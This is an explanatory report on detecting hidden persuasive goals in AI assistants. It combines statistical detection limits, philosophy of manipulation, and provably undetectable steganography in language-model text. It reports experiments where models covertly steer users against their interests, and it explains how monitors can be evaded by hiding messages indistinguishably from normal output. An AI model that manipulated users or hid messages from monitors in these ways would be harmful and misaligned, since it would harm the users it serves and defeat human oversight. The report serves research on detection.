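# Detectability limits for covert manipulation hidden inside permitted AI outputs

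## Hidden goals, monitors and statistical tests

An AI assistant can use its advice to steer a person toward an outcome that someone else chose. Sometimes every reply is a permitted output, meaning that it breaks no rule of the assistant's role when read alone, so a search for violations finds nothing. Detecting the manipulation then requires judging whether the replies look like those an assistant without the hidden goal would have given. Limits on how well anyone can judge this come from the theory of statistical tests and from steganography, the study of hidden messages.

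*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an airline's customer chat. A customer asks whether to take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund, and says money is extremely tight. With no hidden instruction, the language model behind the chat recommends the refund in all 20 samples. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, the same model cites the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher. The reply is polite and on topic, and airlines routinely offer vouchers. The evidence of a hidden goal is the contrast with the 20 refund recommendations, which the customer never sees.

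### The parties, and how a goal gets in

A *developer* trains the model. An *operator*, in this example the airline, deploys it and writes its system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The *user* writes to the assistant and sees only its replies. The *monitor* is whoever tries to detect the hidden goal. Jiang and colleagues call the monitor the auditor and suggest it could be a platform that hosts many companies' assistants, a browser extension on the customer's side, or a consumer-protection body that reads complaint transcripts. Their monitor reads the conversation but not the system prompt.

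The monitor must distinguish between two kinds of assistant. A role-compliant agent follows its stated role and pursues no other goal. The other kind has a hidden persuasive goal, which is an outcome it steers the user toward without the user or the monitor knowing.

The easiest way to install such a goal is through the system prompt. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues used one sentence to tell the model that the objective of the conversation was to get the customer to choose a given option. The developer does not have to know about that sentence.

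Training can also give a model a hidden goal, sometimes deliberately. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models to favour one politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behave as ordinary assistants. A goal can also arise without anyone choosing it. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that models optimised for users' positive feedback learn to target the users most open to manipulation. A model can even acquire a trait from data that another model produced. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, starts from one such finding, known as subliminal learning. A model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the preference, although the numbers have no visible connection with owls.

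All these routes look alike to a monitor who sees only conversations, because in each case the goal makes some replies more probable and others less.

### Two hypotheses about where the replies come from

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. An assistant's behaviour in a given situation is therefore a probability distribution over replies. The distribution for a role-compliant agent is the baseline, P₀, and the distribution for an assistant with the hidden goal is P₁. The monitor sees one or more replies and chooses between two hypotheses, that they came from P₀ or from P₁. A test is any rule for making that choice, such as a trained classifier or a suspicious human reader's judgment.

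To illustrate the definitions, suppose the monitor records only whether the airline's assistant recommends the voucher or the refund. The rates in the table are invented, and the arithmetic based on them does not come from any source.

| Recommendation | Role-compliant agent (P₀) | Hidden goal (P₁) | Likelihood ratio P₁/P₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Refund | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |

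Real rates can be close to these. Across nine open-source models, Jiang and colleagues found that 13.9% of replies pushed the target option when the system prompt contained no goal, and 54.1% did when it openly named that option as the objective. In the airline case, 20 refunds out of 20 don't prove that the baseline rate is zero, because a model that recommended the voucher 14% of the time would still produce that result in about one in twenty samples of that size.

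A *false alarm* occurs when the monitor flags a role-compliant agent, and a *miss* occurs when it fails to flag an agent with a hidden goal. If the monitor flags every voucher recommendation, the false-alarm rate is 20% and the miss rate is 40%. If it flags every output, the miss rate falls to 0% but the false-alarm rate rises to 100%.

The *likelihood ratio* of a reply is its probability under the hidden goal divided by its probability under the baseline. A voucher recommendation is three times as probable under the hidden goal, and a refund recommendation is half as probable. The ratios of independent replies multiply, so two vouchers and a refund give 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5. Most writers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

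### The best possible test

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson analyzed tests that flag an output whenever the likelihood ratio reaches a fixed threshold in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They showed that no other test can have fewer false alarms without more misses, or fewer misses without more false alarms. Their lemma requires both distributions to be fully specified but holds whatever their shape, so it covers whole essays as well as choices between two options.

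Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves it in a few lines. Call the threshold Δ, a positive number. The likelihood-ratio test flags exactly those replies whose probability under P₁ is at least Δ times their probability under P₀. Now take a rival test and look only at the replies on which the two disagree. Those that only the likelihood-ratio test flags have P₁ at least Δ times P₀; those that only the rival flags fall short of that. Adding up over all replies gives

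(rival's misses − misses) ≥ Δ × (false alarms − rival's false alarms),

where the terms without "rival's" belong to the likelihood-ratio test. Whatever the rival saves in false alarms, it pays for in misses at a rate of at least Δ. In the airline example, a monitor who ignores the recommendation and flags a random fifth of conversations has the same 20% false-alarm rate as the voucher rule, but misses 80% of the hidden goals instead of 40%.

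The performance of the best possible test depends on how far apart the two distributions are. The standard measure of this is *total variation distance* (TV). *Modern Mathematical Statistics* (Bates and Tecchio, 2024) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. In the example, the event is a voucher recommendation, and TV is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

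The miss rate and the false-alarm rate of the best test add up to 1 − TV. If hidden goals and role-compliant agents are equally common, the smallest average error that any test can achieve is therefore

(1 − TV)/2.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on detecting machine-written text, derives this from the overlap between the sources. For each possible text, the ideal monitor picks the source more likely to have produced it, so it errs only when the text came from the other source. Here the overlap is 0.2 for the voucher and 0.4 for the refund, or 0.6 in total. The monitor's error rate after reading one recommendation is half of that, 30%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

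Bates and Tecchio give another way to picture the same number. The outputs of any two sources can be paired so that they match with probability 1 − TV. In the airline example, one could run the two assistants side by side and arrange the randomness so that both recommend the voucher in 20% of conversations and both recommend the refund in 40%. In the remaining 40%, the role-compliant agent recommends the refund and the other recommends the voucher. Under this pairing, the hidden goal has no observable effect in 60% of conversations.

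An error of zero requires a TV of exactly 1, which means that every reply possible from one source is impossible from the other. If the software samples from a language model's full distribution, every string has a nonzero probability, so text alone can't identify the source with certainty, although the error can still be tiny.

The half-and-half split is a convention, and it makes detection look easier than it is if hidden goals are rare. Suppose one assistant in a hundred has a hidden goal. A voucher recommendation then raises the odds of a hidden goal from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%, and the rule with the fewest errors is never to flag anything. Low base rates also make better detectors unreliable. In Schnell's example, 1% of essays are machine-written and the detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

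### Relative entropy and AUROC

*Relative entropy*, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average log-likelihood ratio over the replies that one of the sources produces. For the assistant with the hidden goal, this average is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Inverting the ratio and averaging over the role-compliant agent's replies gives about 0.33 nats. Because the two directions give different values, a statement about relative entropy has to specify which one it uses.

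Relative entropy has an advantage over TV because it adds across independent samples. Kandasamy, Bai and Fu (2023) note in *Hypothesis testing and Le Cam's method* that its value for n independent samples is n times its value for one. Ten independent recommendations from the airline's assistant therefore have a relative entropy of 3.8 nats. TV cannot grow this way because it cannot exceed 1, and in the example a second recommendation raises it only from 0.40 to 0.48.

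Experimenters mostly report a different number, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of positive cases a detector catches against its false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%. If a detector ranks vouchers above refunds and compares one reply from each assistant, the hidden-goal reply ranks higher 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time and the two tie 44% of the time, so the AUROC is 48 + 44/2 = 70%.

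*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that no detector's AUROC can exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 82% for the airline example. The best detector there reaches only 70%, because the bound is tight only for some pairs of distributions. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) states that a likelihood-ratio detector attains the bound for any two distributions, but the airline example is a counterexample. It is still true that no detector has a higher AUROC than the likelihood-ratio detector.

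### The prisoners' problem

The theory of hidden messages grew out of a problem that Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape but can communicate only through trustees who work for the warden. The warden allows their letters on condition that he can read everything in them, partly because he hopes to deceive one prisoner with a forgery. The prisoners accept and try to hide the plan inside innocent-looking letters, using what Simmons called a subliminal channel. Later theorists mostly set the forgeries aside and considered a warden who only reads the letters and decides whether each one contains a hidden message. This decision is a hypothesis test, with innocent letters as the baseline. An assistant with a hidden goal is in the prisoner's position, and the monitor is in the warden's. The analogy is imperfect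 because the user who receives the assistant's output is not an accomplice and does not know that anything is hidden in it.

### What "in principle" means

A detector can fail because the evidence is missing or because the detector is poor. Only missing evidence limits every possible test on the same observations. Schnell points out that better algorithms and more training data can bring a detector closer to the ideal rule, but cannot recover information that the text does not contain. With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.4, no test can get below 30% average error on one recommendation.

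An experiment by Amram shows that a particular detector's failure can be misleading. One version of a model had a hidden prompt that gave it a secret desire to harm the user and told it to act helpful, harmless and honest, while another version had no such prompt. After filtering out answers with overt traces of the prompt, Amram asked two language models which version had written the remaining answers. Over batches of 30 answers, GPT-4.1 scored an AUROC of 48%, and the model that had generated the answers scored 36%, worse than guessing. Someone who saw only these results might well have concluded that the answers held no signal.

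Amram used the base model, the same network before its training as an assistant, to measure the probability of each answer after a one-paragraph description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description. The difference in log-probability, summed over 30 answers, separated the two versions with an AUROC of 94%. The method used no labelled examples.

Amram also estimated the ceiling by computing the likelihood ratio with the generating model and the actual hidden prompts. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio gives the most powerful test, though the calculation leaves out the effect of the filtering. On a harder comparison, between a prompt to love owls and a prompt to love eagles, the ratio separated the two sources perfectly with ten responses. Even with 30 responses, the base model reached only 84% on number sequences and 82% on text. A monitor rarely has the exact prompt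 or the generating model's probabilities, so a practical detector can fall far below the ceiling.

Experiments are therefore better at showing that detection is possible than at ruling it out. A successful detector sets a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between two groups of replies, because no detector's error can be smaller than (1 − TV)/2 when the groups are equally common. Jiang and colleagues report that fine-tuned detectors separate pushes that exploit a customer's disclosure from other pushes with 79% accuracy, on test sets with equal numbers of each. The TV between those two groups must therefore be at least about 0.58, even though other detectors in the same study did worse. Because one detector's failure proves little about the next, showing that no test can work requires an argument about the distributions themselves.

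Such an argument must also specify what the monitor observes, because a longer conversation, a second reply or the chance to question the assistant changes the problem. Extra text cannot make the best test worse, as Schnell notes, but it may not make the test better either. Cryptographers also use another kind of limit, which rules out only the tests that a computer could run in a reasonable time. Under this limit, two sources can be far apart in TV even though no monitor with a realistic amount of computing power can tell them apart.

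## Manipulation that breaks no rule

A statistical test can show that an assistant's replies differ from the baseline. Whether the difference amounts to manipulation depends on the definition, which philosophers dispute. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed the competing definitions and found that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

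A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning toward an objective, whether or not it has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. On one recent account, influence harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

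Incentives, intent and harm are each hard to use in a definition of manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it, and researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Some influence looks manipulative but does no obvious harm. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because changing a default takes effort. Carroll and colleagues consider covertness a likely prerequisite for manipulation and use it to distinguish manipulation from related concepts.

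Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it. If the person knows but does not assent, it is coercion, which leaves the victim's judgment intact and removes all but one acceptable option. Deception is an attempt to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate with the truth. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes, and a fact-checker would find no errors.

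### What the manipulator hides

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, gives the best-known definition of manipulation based on covertness. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups this definition with theories on which manipulation bypasses reason, since people cannot reason about an influence they don't notice. But most people also call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, even though both are hard to miss.

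Another version requires only that the intention be covert. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Nagging is a counterexample here too, but the account fits an assistant with a hidden persuasive goal well. The airline's customer knows that the assistant is recommending the voucher but doesn't know why, and may not even wonder. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports that AI advisers with a hidden incentive affected people's decisions even when nobody had explicitly designed them to manipulate. Participants' feedback suggested that users are unlikely to suspect an AI of hidden motives.

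A rival family of theories treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Examples include a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, and attention fixed on something that hardly matters to the choice. A speaker can distort attention and emotion without saying anything untrue.

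Trickery requires someone who intends to trick, so the concept is hard to apply when the influence comes from software. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) proposes a test of indifference instead. Influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the means were not chosen to show the person what reasons they have. Klenk's example is a website owner whose software tries out page designs and automatically adopts the one that sells most. The winning design may mislead customers even though the owner never intended it to.

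### Means that stay inside permitted outputs

Suppose a bank's assistant has a hidden goal of selling the bank's investment fund, and it is helping a customer decide whether to pay off a mortgage early or invest in the fund. In these invented examples, every factual statement is true and the assistant's role allows each reply.

| Means | Example |
|---|---|
| Selective emphasis | The reply spends three paragraphs on the fund's growth and half a sentence on its fee. |
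| Omission | The reply gives the fund's average return and leaves out the year in which it lost 18%. |
| Order | The fund's returns come first. Its risks come last, after a long comparison of account features. |
| Framing | The assistant writes that the fund rose in eight of the past ten years, instead of that it fell in two. |
| Timing | The assistant first mentions the fund on the day the customer reports receiving a bonus. |
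| Use of a disclosed weakness | The customer has said that fear of a poor retirement keeps them awake. The assistant replies that buying today would mean one less thing to lie awake over. |

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured how models use several of these means. Each of their 160 scenarios supplies six facts, three for a decision and three against. Twelve model configurations wrote two summaries from the same facts in the same shuffled order. One summary followed a neutral instruction. The other followed an instruction that gave the model an institutional role and an objective, such as increasing enrolment, without saying how to pursue it.

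The models hardly ever dropped facts. On the omission scale, leaving out one more unfavourable fact per summary would score 0.33, and the largest shift was 0.03. The order of facts changed more, with the share of pairs that put the favourable fact first rising by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Framing shifted toward the objective in all twelve configurations. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" makes it sound lower without changing the number.

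The task probably partly explains the low rate of omission. A summary of six facts has room for all six, while a real adviser selects from hundreds. Neither study examined timing, because Giannouris and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both studied single replies.

Order and framing are difficult to police because every reply has some of each. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and one who gives both must put one first. Some defenders of "nudges", small changes in presentation meant to improve people's choices, conclude that picking the frame deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door. The moral point seems right, but it doesn't help a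 monitor much, because a single deliberate bump can look like an accidental one. A role-compliant agent will also sometimes write that the fund rose in eight years out of ten, so the evidence is in how often an assistant picks the flattering frame.

Judges also find true but misleading statements hard to identify. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders argued for assigned answers, and judges labelled their tactics. The judges agreed least about misleading statements, with a kappa of 0.36 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Persuasion was more successful in conversations with such statements, even after the analysis controlled for other tactics. However, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about persuaders who must stick to the truth.

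### Three questions for a monitor

A monitor can check whether a reply pushes an option, whether it exploits the user, and whether the push comes from a hidden goal. Jiang and colleagues built their detection tasks from these distinctions and show why the results can differ.

A reply *pushes* if it steers the customer toward a particular option. An assistant can have a goal without pushing it. For example, one model was instructed to sell seat selection for $120 but advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for it.

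A reply *exploits* if at least one sentence uses something the customer disclosed as a reason or as pressure to take the option, to decide now, or to stop asking other people. Expressing sympathy or using the disclosure to argue against the option doesn't count. In one test, an assistant's goal was to keep a customer with a head injury away from the emergency room. It wrote that, since the customer felt so overwhelmed, it was best to rest and sleep it off. That reply pushes and exploits. Another assistant talked a calm patient out of a second opinion before spinal surgery by citing the backing of the company's medical and legal teams. That reply only pushes, although it could do as much harm.

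This definition of exploitation is narrower than Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's, which covers weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, such as sensitivity to framing. Only the last of the six means in the bank example meets Jiang and colleagues' definition. Even so, people find it harder to apply than the definition of a push. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.90 for pushing and 0.69 for exploitation.

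The remaining question is whether a hidden goal caused the push. Klenk doubts that wording can ever settle such questions. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or an innocent reminder, and telling which requires knowing the speaker's motive or how the sentence came about. This is a good argument against certainty, but wording can still be evidence if it is more common with a hidden goal than without one. The strength of this evidence depends on how often models push without a hidden goal. Across the 15 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the share of replies that did so ranged from 1.4% to 18.2%.

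### Hard cases

A customer asks the bank's assistant for the arguments in favour of the fund and gets only those. The reply is true but one-sided, because the question was. If the customer had asked which option to choose, the same text would push the fund, and a role-compliant agent would rarely write it. A monitor therefore needs the baseline for the question the customer asked, because a general standard of balance would produce false alarms.

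*A hidden goal that matches the user's interest.* Suppose the bank secretly instructs the assistant to promote the fund, and the fund is the better choice for this customer. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses the gap between stated and hidden intent to help identify manipulation, and the benefit to the user to help decide whether it was wrong. Many philosophers would still see something wrong in this case, since the bank could have given the same advice openly.

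The monitor may have nothing to find. If a role-compliant agent would recommend the fund to this customer in the same words and just as often, the two distributions are identical and the total variation distance (TV) is zero. The goal affects the replies only when a customer would do better with the mortgage. Jiang and colleagues tested only goals that conflicted with the model's own recommendation, so we can learn little from their experiments about goals that agree with good advice.

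An assistant introduces itself as a sales agent for the fund and argues from the fund's merits. It pushes, but this is persuasion because it neither exploits the customer nor hides its goal. But being open about the goal doesn't make every tactic acceptable. Klenk describes an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and who manipulates the buyers even if they know exactly why the smell is there. Disclosure can also be partial, as when a bank admits that it sells funds but not that one of them pays it a double commission.

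Suppose a model favours the bank's fund because its training text happened to praise that fund. Trickery theories don't count this as manipulation, because nobody intended to trick anyone. Klenk's test also excludes purely accidental influence, but it would include a model that learned to favour the fund because training rewarded sales. In both cases, a monitor would find a bias towards the fund but no instruction to promote it. Whether a detection test picks up the bias depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the same model without the operator's instructions, both versions have the bias, so comparing them won't reveal it.

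### Covertness and social norms

Nobody is aware of everything that shapes a decision, so a definition of covertness has to specify what the person must know. Klenk lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, and how the message was produced as possibilities. If the person must know how the message was produced, all unlabeled AI-written text would be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues add the system's training and its decision procedure, and they doubt that any one answer fits every context.

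The natural solution is to appeal to what people can reasonably expect. Car buyers expect the dealer to want a sale, but patients don't expect their doctor to earn a commission on prescriptions. These expectations are social norms, which differ between relationships and change over time. If customers came to assume that every company's chatbot is selling something, the airline's voucher reply would become less covert even if its wording stayed the same. A monitor therefore could not measure covertness from the replies alone, because covertness also depends on what customers assume. Klenk adds the moral worry that if exposure ends manipulation by definition, the burden shifts to victims, who have to become more alert.

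A monitor can avoid most of this by measuring departure from a stated role. The operator states what the assistant is for, the monitor estimates how an agent doing only that would reply, and a test compares the estimate with the actual reply. Nobody has to establish what the customer knew or expected. Giannouris and colleagues do something close to this when they score each summary against a neutral summary from the same model.

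Defining the assistant's role still requires a judgment about norms. "Help customers choose" leaves open whether the assistant may favour the company's own products. Giannouris and colleagues left job titles out of their neutral instruction because a title such as "enrolment specialist" already implies a wish for more enrolments. With the title in the baseline, some of the distortion would have counted as normal. Still, it is easier to argue about a role once, in public, before anyone reads a conversation, than to argue about every reply.

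A departure from the stated role is limited evidence of manipulation, because a software update or an accidental bias can also move replies away from the baseline. If an operator writes the sales goal into the stated role, the monitor has no departure to detect, even if no customer ever reads the statement.

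## When no test can tell two text sources apart

A monitor can find a hidden goal only if the replies differ from the baseline. Steganographers have worked out how small a sender can make this difference and when it disappears. In their setting, a sender hides a message in *stego text*, which has to pass for *cover text*, the innocent text the sender would otherwise produce. Cover text has distribution P₀, and stego text has distribution P₁.

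### Cachin's definition of security

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed the standard definition in 1998 and published a journal version in 2004. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, build on it. A scheme is *ε-secure* if the relative entropy between cover text and stego text is at most ε:

D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) ln[P₀(x)/P₁(x)] ≤ ε.

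A method of hiding messages in text is *perfectly secure* if the relative entropy between the distributions of cover text and text carrying a hidden message is zero, which means the two distributions are identical. The definition assumes a monitor who knows the exact distribution of cover text and lacks only the secret key and the sender's random choices. Any limit on what this monitor can detect also applies to monitors who know less.

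The value of ε restricts every possible test. A test sorts texts into flagged and unflagged ones, and sorting outcomes into groups cannot increase relative entropy. A monitor with false-alarm rate α and miss rate β therefore has to satisfy

α ln[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β] ≤ ε.

Suppose ε is 0.02 nats per reply. (The worked numbers here and in the rest of this section are this report's own.) A monitor who never raises a false alarm must miss at least e^(−0.02), or 98%, of the stego replies. A monitor who accepts false alarms on 5% of innocent replies can catch at most about 11% of the stego replies, compared with 5% from flagging replies at random.

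Pinsker's inequality turns relative entropy into a limit on total variation distance:

TV ≤ √(D/2).

If the relative entropy between cover and stego text is 0.02 nats, their total variation distance (TV) is at most √0.01 = 0.1. No test on a single reply can then have an average error below 45% when the two kinds of text are equally common. Some pairs of sources come very close to this TV limit. For example, if a role-compliant agent recommends the airline voucher in 50% of conversations and another assistant recommends it in 60%, the relative entropy is 0.0204 nats and TV is exactly 0.1.

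### What a hundred replies do

A hundred independent replies at 0.02 nats each come to 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives TV ≤ 1, which no longer limits the monitor. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still does:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)).

To prove the bound, let B be the sum of √(P₀P₁) over all texts, which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no text in common. Because the logarithm is concave, ln B is at least −D/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives B² ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV². Together these give TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), which is stronger than the trivial bound TV ≤ 1 whenever the relative entropy D is finite.

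| Independent replies | Total relative entropy (nats) | Highest TV by Pinsker | Highest TV by Bretagnolle–Huber | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 34% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 3.5% |

A scheme that is nearly undetectable in one reply can therefore be easy to detect across a hundred. The last column gives only a lower bound on a monitor's error, and how close a monitor can get to it depends on the kind of departure. In the voucher example, the best rule after 100 conversations is to flag an assistant that has recommended the voucher at least 56 times. This rule has an average error of about 16%.

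Now suppose that stego text differs from cover text only in a telltale phrase, which appears in just under 2% of stego replies and never in cover text. The relative entropy is again 0.02 nats per reply. The phrase has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 100 stego replies, so a monitor that flags text only if the phrase appears has an average error of about 7%. Cachin's definition allows this because it averages over cover text, where the phrase never occurs. If it averaged over stego text instead, the relative entropy would be infinite.

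A sender who expects the monitor to collect many replies has to make each one diverge less from normal output. To keep the monitor's error rate at 45% or more over 100 replies, the sender can let each reply diverge by only 0.0002 nats. In the voucher example, that means recommending the voucher in 51% of conversations instead of 60%. With perfect security, the divergence is zero for every reply, so collecting more replies doesn't help the monitor.

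### Perfect security and couplings

With perfect security, text can depend on a hidden message and still have the same distribution as text with no message in it. This is possible because the monitor doesn't know the message, so the distribution it sees is an average over all the messages the sender might have hidden.

Take a vocabulary of two words, "Hello" and "Hi". A role-compliant agent opens 70% of its replies with "Hello" and 30% with "Hi". The sender wants to hide one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Using "Hello" for 0 and "Hi" for 1 would produce each greeting half the time, for a TV of 0.2, and a monitor who counted greetings would soon notice. The sender can instead follow this table, which gives the probability of each combination:

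| | "Hello" | "Hi" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Hidden bit 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

If the bit is 0, the sender always writes "Hello". If it is 1, the sender writes "Hello" two times in five and "Hi" three times in five. The column totals equal the baseline, so the relative entropy is zero. The greeting still carries information, because "Hi" always means 1 and "Hello" means 0 five times in seven. Someone who knows the table therefore guesses the bit correctly 80% of the time.

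The monitor may also know the table and can make the same guess, but the guess doesn't help. The sender has already scrambled the real message with the secret key, so the scrambled bit looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. Applying the table to innocent greetings would produce guesses with exactly the same statistics.

A table of this kind is called a *coupling*. It is a joint distribution whose row totals give the distribution of messages and whose column totals give the distribution of cover text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure exactly when a coupling induces it, meaning that the scheme picks the text for each message with probabilities proportional to the entries in that message's row.

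A scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it follows a coupling. If it follows a coupling, its texts occur with the frequencies in the column totals, which are those of cover text. Conversely, any perfectly secure scheme gives a table of how often each message occurs with each text. The row totals are the distribution of messages, and the column totals are the distribution of stego text. Perfect security makes the distribution of stego text equal to that of cover text, so the table is a coupling.

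Under the theorem, a perfectly secure scheme can still be useless. A table with 35% and 15% in both rows is also a coupling, but the receiver learns nothing about the bit from its greetings. Couplings differ in how much the receiver can learn, which determines how many hidden bits each word can carry.

For real text, the table would need a row for every message and a column for every possible reply, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built the coupling piece by piece. They tested the method on the language model GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. They measured a relative entropy about as small as the computer's rounding errors, while three earlier methods produced values many orders of magnitude larger.

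The method has practical problems. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the receiver sometimes decodes bits wrongly, and the calculation is impractically slow over a language model's whole vocabulary. In *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to any discrete distribution, however large, and raised the rate at which it transmits messages. Decoding errors and slow calculation affect the sender and receiver but don't give the monitor a test for hidden messages.

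### Monitors with limited computing power

Perfect security requires a long key. To scramble a message so that it is exactly random, the sender needs as many secret random bits as the message has, and can use each only once. Practical ciphers stretch a short key instead, so their output looks random only to someone who cannot search through all the keys.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) bases a weaker definition on this limit. It describes a game in which the monitor may first draw any number of samples of cover text, then submits messages of its choice to a system. The system either hides each message and returns the stego text, or ignores each message and returns fresh cover text of the same length. The monitor has to guess which the system is doing.

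The monitor's *advantage* is the difference between its probabilities of answering "stego text" in the two cases. For a monitor with unlimited computing power, the largest possible advantage is the TV between what it would see in the two cases. Hopper and colleagues consider only monitors whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key. The scheme is secure if every such monitor's advantage is *negligible*, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer.

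Two text sources can be almost completely different in total variation distance even when no practical test can tell them apart. With a 128-bit key, a monitor could in principle try every key until one decoded the texts into the messages the monitor had submitted. This test would hardly ever be wrong if the texts were long enough, but at a trillion keys per second it would take about 10¹⁹ years.

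The security proof works by reduction. The scheme uses a *pseudorandom function*, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone who has limited computing power and lacks the key. If the function were truly random, the stego text would have exactly the same distribution as cover text, and every monitor's advantage would be zero. Any monitor that does better must therefore be detecting the difference between the pseudorandom function and a random one, so running it would break the function with little extra computation.

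Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Conversely, Hopper and colleagues showed that secure steganography, in their sense, requires one-way functions, because a secure way of hiding messages is also a way of encrypting them, and secret-key encryption of this kind requires one-way functions. Secure steganography therefore exists if and only if one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although much of modern cryptography relies on their existence.

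Their construction also needs some unpredictability in the cover text, because a sender who always has to write the same thing can't hide anything in it. They divide the text into blocks and require every possible block to have a probability below one half, whatever came before it.

### Hiding messages in a language model's replies

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software uses random numbers to pick one. Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, left the probabilities unchanged and made the random numbers depend on a secret key and a hidden message. In one example, Llama 2 wrote an email asking a professor for an easier exam, and the text encoded the initials of the user who had requested the email.

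Zamir proved that no monitor with polynomial running time can tell the altered model from the original, even if it can send both models many prompts and base each prompt on the earlier replies. The proof assumes only that pseudorandom functions exist. It follows that the hidden message does not noticeably lower the quality of the text, since such a drop would let a monitor tell the models apart.

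The message gets through only if the reply meets two entropy conditions. Zamir measures a reply's entropy as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so less probable replies have higher entropy.

- *The reply needs enough entropy in total*, at least in proportion to the length of the key. Highly probable replies come up again and again, and a sender who altered how often they appear would change frequencies that a monitor can count.
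- *The entropy has to be spread through the text.* One very surprising word in an otherwise predictable reply is not enough. In any sufficiently long stretch of r words or word pieces, the entropy must grow somewhat faster than the square root of r.

Ordinary prose should easily meet the second condition, because its entropy grows roughly in proportion to its length. A one-word answer or a fixed legal disclaimer would fail the first condition. A deterministic model, which always gives the same reply to the same prompt, cannot send an undetectable message.

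Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, obtained a similar guarantee for messages that survive damage. An error-correcting code adds redundancy so that the receiver can reconstruct a message after some of its bits have changed. This redundancy creates a pattern that a monitor could detect, but Christ and Gunn constructed codes whose pattern is visible only with a decoding key. Without the key, any polynomial number of encoded messages look like random bits to a monitor with limited computing power, so replies generated from them look like the model's ordinary replies. The receiver can still recover the message after random changes to any constant fraction of the text's bits below one half, provided the text has enough entropy.

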